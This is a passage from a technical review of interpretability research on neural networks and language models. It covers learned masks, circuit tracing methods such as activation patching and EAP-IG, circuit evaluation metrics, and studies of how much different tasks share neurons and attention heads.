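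They measured the overlap between masks in one ResNet50 that judged "inside" and number. Different masks for the same step should overlap if the network carries out each step in a specific place.

| Masks compared | IoU across layers |
|---|---|
| Three masks for "inside" | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Three masks for number | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| "Inside" with number | 0.03 to 0.32 |

In every layer, masks for different steps overlapped less than masks for the same step. The comparison between steps counted only the weights that all three masks for a step shared. The masks for "inside" were almost identical, so that sub-network seems well defined. The masks for number overlapped much less, which suggests that several different sets of weights could perform this step.

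The overlap between the steps is low partly because the masks kept few weights. Each "inside" mask kept about 27% of the available weights and each number mask about 15%. Two random selections of these sizes would have an IoU of about 0.11, slightly higher than the measured overlap in most layers. The steps seem to use largely unrelated weights.

### When a mask creates the function it finds

The main objection to all of these studies is that a mask might create a function instead of revealing one. A large network contains a huge number of sub-networks, and training a mask searches them for one that performs the task. Earlier research had shown that masks could make networks with random, untrained weights perform simple tasks. If a mask can find an addition sub-network in a network that never learned to add, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence of how that network adds.

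Lepori and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiments on untrained networks. Learning masks again produced sub-networks that did better on their own step than on the other. For ResNet50, these scores did not differ significantly from the trained networks' scores in any of six comparisons. Even a specialized sub-network with high accuracy can therefore come from the mask search rather than from the network's training.

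The deletion test distinguished trained networks from untrained ones much better. When the researchers deleted a sub-network from an untrained ResNet50, the remaining network scored no better than chance on either step. In untrained versions of BERT-Small, deletion often harmed the step that should have survived more than the other step. Trained and untrained networks differed significantly in 7 of 10 deletion comparisons. The control is imperfect because the untrained networks used settings that the researchers had chosen for the trained ones, and a separate search for settings might have produced stronger effects. Even so, it is good reason to give more weight to what happens after a deletion than to how well a sub-network performs alone.

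By this standard, the addition mask's 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication could in principle be a product of the search. The double-addition result is stronger because deleting the weights for one sum left the other nearly intact. No comparable deletion test supports the 99.9% from VGG16.

Csordás and colleagues addressed the objection in another way, by masking about half of a network's layers and leaving the rest complete. If the masked layers had computed something new, the unmasked layers should not have been able to use their results. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case, which suggests that the masks had mostly preserved the original computation.

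The exception was a large feedforward network for the double-addition task, when the mask covered its early layers. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the network had several parallel ways to calculate each sum and that the mask had cut some of them in half. When they deleted one sum's sub-network from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers intact, the network still got about 90% of those sums right, which supports their explanation. A mask may find only one of several sub-networks that can each do the task, so understanding that one would not fully explain how the network adds two numbers.

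*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises another doubt about learned masks. If the deleted weights play no part in a task, deleting only some of them, or only shrinking them, should have the same effect as deleting them all. Suppose a mask deletes two connections that add 5 and −5 to the same total. Deleting both changes nothing, whereas deleting only one shifts the total by 5 and may ruin the answer. According to the paper, learned masks are very unlikely to survive partial deletions chosen to do the most damage, so their sub-networks are unlikely to match the network's real mechanism. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, made by researchers who propose a rival method, but the test is stricter than any the mask studies used.

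### Masks on closely related tasks

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, also found both shared and specialized weights, with more sharing in early layers and more specialization in later ones. They built their masks by silencing one weight at a time instead of learning which weights to keep.

Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, learned masks for a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle toward a chosen species, such as a crab, a shell or an octopus. After they removed the weights that no task used, 98.2% of the remaining weights belonged to every task's sub-network and only about 1.5% were specific to a task, almost the opposite of the double-addition result. In a simpler grid world, where the network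 had to collect objects of a given color, the figures were 96.8% and 1.6%.

Steering toward a crab and steering toward a shell require nearly the same skill and use the same inputs and outputs, so the extensive sharing fits the earlier finding that sharing depends on inputs and outputs. But the masks may also exaggerate the sharing. They removed only a third of the weights in the underwater network and an eighth in the grid world, and Csordás and colleagues warn that a weak penalty makes sub-networks appear to share more than they do. Csordás and colleagues also found more sharing in networks that had not learned their task well, and Liu and colleagues report that the underwater network had settled on a mediocre strategy.

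About 85% of the task-specific weights in the underwater network connect to the inputs that specify which species to find. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses these inputs to distinguish the tasks. It surely does, but the way the inputs are coded would produce much of this pattern anyway. Each species has its own input, which is 1 when the vehicle should find that species and 0 otherwise. During the crab task, the shell input is always 0, so its weights have no effect and the penalty removes them from the crab mask. They can then remain only in the shell mask, so they count as specific to the shell task.

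## Tracing a task's circuit in a language model

Researchers have mostly used learned masks on small networks. They more often trace a circuit to find the part of a language model that performs a task. To do this, they replace activations inside the model and follow the effects to the output. A circuit can show more than a mask because it includes how information moves between parts. But a circuit, like a mask, can reproduce the model's behavior without being the mechanism the model normally uses.

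### The model as a graph

The nodes of the graph are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects two nodes if the output of one can affect the input of the other. Because all nodes add their results to the same residual stream, each one has an edge to every node that runs after it. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, which makes 156 nodes. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges. There are this many because each head has three separate inputs. Two determine which positions the head attends to, and one determines what it copies from them.

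A circuit is a small part of this graph that connects the input to the output and accounts for the model's behavior on one task. The nodes can also be single neurons, which gives a more detailed picture but raises the number of candidates to hundreds of thousands. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the search for circuits assumes that each of the smallest parts performs exactly one operation. Superposition makes this assumption doubtful for neurons, and larger parts may well perform several operations too.

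Circuits are one way to describe a network's internal workings. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions another, from studies in the 1990s that described a recurrent network as a machine that moves between states as it reads a sentence. Most current work on language models uses graphs instead.

### Patching one activation at a time

Activation patching requires two inputs that differ in one respect relevant to the task. For subject-verb agreement, they could be "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". The researcher measures the model's preference as its score for "are" minus its score for "is". Suppose this difference is 3 for the plural input and −3 for the singular one.

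The researcher first runs the model on the singular sentence and stores all its activations. The researcher then runs it on the plural sentence, replacing one head's output with the stored value from the singular sentence and letting all later parts recompute. If the preference drops from 3 to 0.5, the head carries much of the information that the subject is plural. If it stays at 3, the head makes no difference to the choice between "is" and "are", though it may still do something that both sentences require, such as signaling that a verb comes next. Patching an edge works the same way, except that only one later node receives the changed value.

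If the effect exceeds a chosen threshold, the edge becomes part of the circuit. Testing every edge in GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs for a single pair of sentences, and over 32 million for a thousand pairs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes longer.

### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching replaces these separate runs with an estimate based on gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the preference changes when an activation changes slightly. The estimate is

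effect ≈ (activation on the singular sentence − activation on the plural sentence) × gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.8 on the plural sentence and 0.2 on the singular one, and the gradient is 1.5. The estimated effect is (0.2 − 0.8) × 1.5 = −0.9, so patching this neuron should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.9. Running the model once on each sentence, plus one backward pass to compute the gradients, provides the numbers for every edge. An edge usually carries a list of numbers, so its estimated effect is the sum of each difference times its own gradient.

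This estimate assumes that the gradient is constant from 0.8 to 0.2. As *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) explains, a fully active neuron can have a gradient near zero even when it is critical to the output. Suppose the preference rises by 3 for each unit of activation up to 0.5 and then stays level. At 0.8 the gradient is 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect. But replacing 0.8 with 0.2 would lower the preference by 0.9, because the activation falls 0.3 below the point where the curve levels off.

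Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five evenly spaced points, the activations in the example are 0.32, 0.44, 0.56, 0.68 and 0.8, and the gradients are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. The gradients average 1.2, which gives an estimated effect of −0.72, much closer to −0.9. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, mixes the number lists for the words of the two sentences in five proportions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients.

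Hanna and colleagues built a circuit from these scores by selecting a fixed number of edges with a greedy search. They ignored the sign of each score, since an edge that pushes the model toward the wrong answer is also part of how the model behaves. They then removed nodes that no longer had a path in or out. They wanted the circuit to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its edges. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG reproduced the model's behavior at least as well as circuits from plain attribution patching, although full activation patching sometimes produced better circuits than either.

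EAP-IG is still widely used. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the state of the art among intervention-based methods and proposes an alternative that infers the edges by regression on recorded activations. Which method takes less compute depends partly on how many parts of the model the researcher includes.

### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

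A circuit is sufficient, or faithful, if it reproduces the model's behavior when the rest of the model can't contribute useful information. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the plural sentence but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the singular one. They then calculate

faithfulness = (circuit's result − result on the singular sentence) / (full model's result − result on the singular sentence)

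With full results of 3 and −3, a circuit that reaches 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 0.9.

A circuit is necessary if the model performs worse without it. Since removing any large part of a model can hurt performance, Li and Subramani separately remove a random set of parts from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, for comparison. Suppose accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 30% without the circuit and 75% without the random set. Necessity is then (75 − 30)/90, or 50%.

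A circuit is minimal if it has no superfluous parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four versions of minimality and illustrates them with a network that has two inputs, *x1* and *x2*, each 0 or 1. Part 1 outputs *x2*, and parts 2 and 3 both output *x1*. Parts 4 and 5 output 1 if the inputs differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network always outputs *x2*.

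| Version | Requirement | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known part breaks the circuit | All six parts: part 1 is essential, although part 6 does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3, although 2 and 3 could go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
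| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer parts works | Part 1 |

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The best-known example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference across all cases was 3.56.

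Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, looking first for heads that affect it directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position in the text.

Three of the circuit's seven groups of heads carry out the main steps of a simple procedure. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this information on and steer the next group's attention away from "John", the subject of the sentence. Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When Wang and colleagues tested copying separately, the name they fed to a name-mover head was among its top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

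To test the circuit's faithfulness, they replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's lead for the right name. They also tested whether each head was needed, and every one changed the lead by at least 1% in some test. However, they left the MLP blocks in place. The model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first, so the 26 heads are not a complete mechanism.

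When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-mover heads, the lead fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. A circuit can therefore be faithful and still omit parts that would do the job if others failed. To address this, they also tested for completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, the results for the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's original lead of 3.56.

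In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván found problems with the tests. Removing parts from an incomplete circuit can make it complete, and a circuit that is faithful, complete and minimal by these definitions can contain a smaller circuit that also meets all three. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the cases that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

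### How the choice of ablation affects the result

A circuit's score depends on what replaces the activations outside it. Wang and colleagues avoided setting these activations to zero because later parts of a model may rely on a node's usual output, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to the task. Replacing the output with its average preserves what is usual and removes only what varies between sentences. Patching in activations from a contrasting sentence has a similar advantage.

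Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case in which zeroing neurons and replacing their activations gave conflicting results. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had to choose the right capital from two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This suggests that the selected neurons help the model recall capitals, but the lead barely changed when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions.

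This is because these neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. The model depends on their constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital. A random control can't reveal this problem, so Yavuz recommends also patching with activations from other questions. The choice of ablation matters less in other cases. For example, Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

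### Several circuits for one task

In the six-part network, two different circuits pass the same tests. Part 1 alone and parts 2 and 4 together are each faithful on every possible input, and neither circuit has superfluous parts. Someone who found part 1 would conclude that the network copies *x2*, while someone who found parts 2 and 4 would conclude that it checks whether the inputs differ and combines the result with *x1*.

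Yavuz looked for such alternatives in three language models with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering "Scar" requires first identifying the main character as Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question for the first step, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models then preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

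Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

| Model | Cases in which separate subsets each changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 |
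| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 |

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for this comparison after seeing some of the data. The search covered only 12 neurons per question, so it could have missed alternatives elsewhere in the model. But a group of neurons that can change an answer is not a full circuit for producing it, so Yavuz's results are better evidence that different interventions can have the same effect than that the model has several complete mechanisms.

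Yavuz also cites studies of full circuits. Méloux and colleagues found several circuits for the same behavior in small networks trained on toy tasks, and sometimes several interpretations of one circuit. Chen and colleagues found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including a very sparse one in which no single edge was essential.

The search method also affects which circuit researchers find. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different measure of how much each part contributed. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average IoU of only 0.23 when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they were neurons. The model may contain several valid circuits, at least one method may make mistakes, or both. A part's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model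 doesn't use it for the task.

### Searches that are too hard, and some that are not

Better search methods can't remove all of these problems. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many of the searches are intractable in the worst case. The proofs concern circuits of single neurons in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), but transformers contain MLP blocks, so the results also matter for neuron circuits in language models.

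It is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most *k* neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one input. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and so presumably harder. It is also NP-hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, a small set to patch, or a small set that includes part of every sufficient circuit. Limiting the network's depth doesn't make these problems tractable. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation for the main versions.

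A circuit can pass its tests and later fail, partly because researchers test it on a finite set of examples. This is much easier than proving that the circuit matches the model on every input. A circuit that matches the model on sentences with one structure, for instance, may not match it on sentences with another.

A computer can still find a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input in polynomial time. It puts the neurons in any order and checks whether the network gives the same output without the first half. If it does, the computer removes more, and if not, it removes fewer, until it finds a point where removing one more neuron changes the output. With 350,208 neurons, this takes at most 19 tests. The remaining neurons form a sufficient circuit, and the search identifies one neuron that the circuit needs, but thousands of the others may be superfluous.

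Adolfi and colleagues also point out that many of the single-input problems can be translated for SAT solvers, which often work well in practice. It is also feasible to check whether a network can tolerate losing neurons from a given set, if the set is small. Real networks may have a structure that makes the hard searches easier than the worst case, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

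Hadad and colleagues developed a method that finds circuits with provable guarantees, using a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network for every input in a continuous range. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input and use the verifier to check that the outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The method starts from the full network, tries removing one part at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof succeeds. Each guarantee covers small changes to a batch of three images. The table compares these circuits with ordinary ones, which the researchers checked only on samples.

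| Images | Parts in the network | Average parts in the proven circuit | Average time to find it | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| Runways | 8 filters | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 9.5% |

The proven circuits are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones, so the low figures in the last column are due more to inadequate checking than to too few parts.

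A second guarantee covers the choice of ablation by requiring the circuit to work for any activations of the removed parts within the range that small changes to the images can produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by replacing activations with zeros or averages met this standard. On CIFAR-10, the circuits that provably met it took 90 minutes each to find and did little to simplify the network, since they kept an average of 65.6 of its 72 filters (91%).

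Hadad and colleagues did not test any language models. If each attention head and MLP block counts as a node, GPT-2 small has only about twice as many nodes as the largest network they tested, but each node is far more complicated. They acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

Despite these difficulties, a circuit may be useful without being unique or minimal. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for circuits that are easier to find and still help researchers predict or control a model. Even a quasi-minimal circuit identifies one neuron whose removal will break the circuit. An engineer who wants to change a model's answer may need only one set of neurons that reliably changes it, even if other sets would also work.

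Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this view. Because GPT-2's circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they predicted that repeating both names would cause errors. They tested this by adding a sentence to the middle of the prompt that mentioned the correct name again, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was only 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in them.

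Yavuz tested predictions about neurons more directly in the experiment with the Lion King question. The subsets with the largest effects on one wording also had the largest effects on other wordings, with typical correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Yavuz could therefore predict from one wording which neurons would change the answer to another. The same 12 neurons had little effect on unrelated questions.

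Predictions of this kind can be accurate without explaining the model's answer, though. In the experiment with capitals, the effects of setting neurons to zero also carried over to new wordings, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. But those neurons had nearly the same activations whichever capital was correct, so they can't explain why the model chose Paris over Stockholm.

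## How far the sub-networks of different tasks overlap in language models

If a language model uses separate parts for addition and subject-verb agreement, a researcher can explain one without the other, and an engineer can change one without damaging the other. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models are divided this way and seem to reach opposite conclusions. Han, Andreas and colleagues, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that unrelated tasks rely on largely different neurons. Li and Subramani found that even unrelated tasks share most of their attention heads and MLP blocks. Much of the disagreement arises because Li and Subramani measured larger parts of the model, but this doesn't explain all of it.

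### How to read an overlap figure

Suppose the sub-networks of two tasks have an IoU (shared parts divided by all parts in either) of 10%. Whether that is high depends on how large the sub-networks are. If each is a random fraction *p* of the model's parts, they share a fraction *p*² and together cover 2*p* − *p*², so the expected IoU is

*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

The IoU expected by chance is 5.3% for sub-networks that contain 10% of the parts and 0.05% for those that contain 0.1%. An IoU of 10% is therefore about twice chance for the larger sub-networks and 200 times chance for the smaller ones.

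Random selection can be too weak a baseline, because some search methods favor certain kinds of parts. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, but only 26 are MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani selected the top 10% (23 parts) for each task, one of their two methods chose almost only MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 must share at least 20, so their IoU can't fall below 77%, however different the tasks are. A fairer control would use random sets with the same mix of heads and blocks.

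Unequal circuit sizes limit how high the IoU can be. In the same model, the neuron circuit for one set of science questions contains 173 neurons and the circuit for a multiple-choice task about colors contains 6,874, so their IoU can't exceed about 2.5%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

Knowing how well two searches agree on a single task also helps in interpreting the overlap between tasks. The masks that Csordás and colleagues trained twice for the same pair of image classes had an IoU of 93%, so a much lower IoU between two different tasks would have been evidence that the tasks differ. If two searches for the same task have an IoU of only 20%, an IoU of 20% between two tasks is no such evidence.

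Overlap only counts parts, so researchers also need to test what the parts do. In cross-task ablation, they remove the circuit for task B and measure the damage to task A. Li and Subramani summarize the results as a specificity gap:

specificity gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on task A without another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by an average of 25, the gap is 35 points. If both lower it by 60, the gap is zero, which means the addition circuit is important for addition but not specific to it.

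Cross-task faithfulness tests whether one task's circuit is sufficient for another task. It is the faithfulness score of task B's circuit on task A, where 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior on task A. The results can differ from those of ablation, because removing a part that every task needs will cause damage, but that part alone may not be enough to perform any of the tasks.

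### Shared heads in GPT-2

Earlier studies of overlap mostly compared tasks that seemed related. As Li and Subramani report, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in 2024 that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about colored objects. Other researchers found shared circuits for continuing different kinds of sequences and for making similar string edits.

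The researchers took the shared parts as a sign that the tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani object that a part may appear in both circuits just because every task needs it. If the indirect-object circuit also shared 78% of its heads with an addition circuit, the overlap would be weak evidence about how the model handles names and colors. The comparison should therefore include unrelated tasks as well as related ones.

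### Neurons that group tasks by domain

Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They divided the tasks into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. A typical physical task is to determine whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and a typical social task is to infer how someone feels after winning a competition. Many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so their assignment to a domain is partly a hypothesis.

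Each task consists of pairs of inputs with different correct answers, such as "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the correct answer. They added up each neuron's scores over all examples and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 per task, depending on the model.

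The average IoU was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains, compared with 0.05% expected by chance. For sets of equal size, this means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons if they come from the same domain and about 6% if they don't. So even related tasks have mostly different top neurons, but unrelated tasks still share about 60 times as many as random sets would.

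Han and colleagues then ran cross-task ablations. While the model performed one task, they replaced the values of the top neurons for another task with those neurons' values on the paired input with the opposite answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Tasks | IoU within the domain | IoU with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
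|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average overlap within a domain would be about 11% and the average loss about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, whose neurons did more damage within the domain than outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

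A clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by their shared neurons, without using the researchers' domain labels. The groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The neurons for different domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons are also common in early layers.

In one case, Han and colleagues removed larger groups of neurons from Qwen2.5-32B and asked it how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. Without its top language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Without its top physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. This is a single example, but the table shows the same pattern across many tasks.

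### Is it the ability or the wording?

Tasks from one domain also use similar words, so the model might group them by vocabulary rather than by the reasoning they require. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by how similar their prompts were. Clusters based on the meaning of whole sentences matched the domains best, with a score of 0.39, about half the score for clusters based on shared neurons. Clusters based on a simple comparison of words scored 0.12. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers adjusted for each measure of prompt similarity, though the effect was smallest when they adjusted for sentence meaning.

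They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It got both versions of a question right 77% of the time on language, but only 3% to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, and the model scored below that on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a question.

GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on a model's ability to do the tasks. The control shows that the method doesn't produce four groups regardless of the model, but it can't show that ability explains the difference, because GPT-2 is also 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. Attribution patching also has little to trace if a model ignores the difference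 between two inputs.

The format of the tasks may explain some of the overlap, and none of the controls isolates this effect. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a question. Han and colleagues measured the neurons at the last token before the answer, where the form of the expected answer may matter a great deal. Csordás and colleagues found in much smaller networks that sharing depends more on common inputs and outputs than on similar operations.

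### Heads and blocks that every task uses

Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of those 1,000 circuits.

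This procedure let them test whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur from one example to the next. Han and colleagues did not test this. If every example's circuit were a random tenth of the model, almost no part would appear in half of the circuits, and the task's circuit would be empty.

Li and Subramani ran everything with two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, and at two sizes of part.

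| Parts and method | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. The 5.4-point difference comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was close to zero.

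Removing a task's own neuron circuit hurt performance on that task much more than removing another task's circuit, but very few neurons recurred across examples. Removing those few still lowered the model's accuracy by about half on average, beyond the effect of removing random neurons.

The indirect-object task was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a likely reason in Gemma 2 2B by repeating the experiment with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into simpler pieces. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples did not affect accuracy, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary between examples.

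Otherwise, the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, although their circuits had about a tenth as many parts. Using features instead of neurons did not resolve the trade-off in this model.

The overlap between tasks explains why circuits of heads and blocks are not task-specific. With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average IoU of 56%. That is more than twice the 23% between the two methods' circuits for a single task, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG returned identical circuits for logic and the indirect-object task, which is stronger evidence that the method tends to select MLP blocks than that the tasks are similar.

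The shared parts still matter, however. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into the parts that both tasks use and the parts that only one uses, this time counting only parts that appeared in every example. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared parts did the most damage. Removing the parts exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception: removing its exclusive parts eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

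In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it often contributes little. Another attends to the important parts of the prompt, such as the digits in an addition or the names in the indirect-object task. These heads seem to perform functions that many tasks need.

### What the size of the parts explains

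Both studies find that different tasks rely on different neurons, and Li and Subramani find heavy sharing only among larger parts. These results are compatible because tasks can use different neurons within the same blocks. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. If one task uses ten neurons in every block and another uses ten different ones, their IoU is 0% when we count neurons and 100% when we count blocks. Removing a whole block would then harm both tasks.

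The two studies also measure different kinds of specificity. Han and colleagues measured how much removing one task's neurons damaged other tasks, leaving out the damage to the task itself. Their results show that neurons are specific to a domain, but the loss of 25.9 points on related tasks is evidence that they are not specific to a single task. Li and Subramani tested specificity to a single task, but only two of their tasks were closely related, the easy and hard science questions. These two shared 35% to 56% of their neurons, while every other pair shared less than 20%.

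The studies still differ on how much removing one task's neurons harms unrelated tasks. Han and colleagues report a loss of 2.5 points. Li and Subramani found that in Gemma 2 2B, four of the six tasks lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were removed. One likely reason is that Li and Subramani removed more neurons. Their largest circuit in that model contains 2.9% of all neurons, compared with 0.1% in the main experiments by Han and colleagues, who also tested other cutoffs. The overlaps in the table are averages for all six models, while the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B alone and give the four domains equal weight.

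| Neurons kept per task | Chance IoU | IoU, same domain | IoU, different domains | Loss, same domain | Loss, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 0.025% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

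With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap between domains is almost as high as the overlap within them, and unrelated tasks lose 16.6 points. Domains are therefore clearly separated only among the most influential neurons. If explaining a task also requires many weaker neurons, the explanation will include many that other tasks use too.

Model size probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Li and Subramani used much smaller models, which may have less room for specialized neurons, but they also set activations to zero instead of replacing them with values from another input. They acknowledge that the trade-off between consistency and specificity might disappear in larger models. No one has yet repeated their consistency test on the models that Han and colleagues used.

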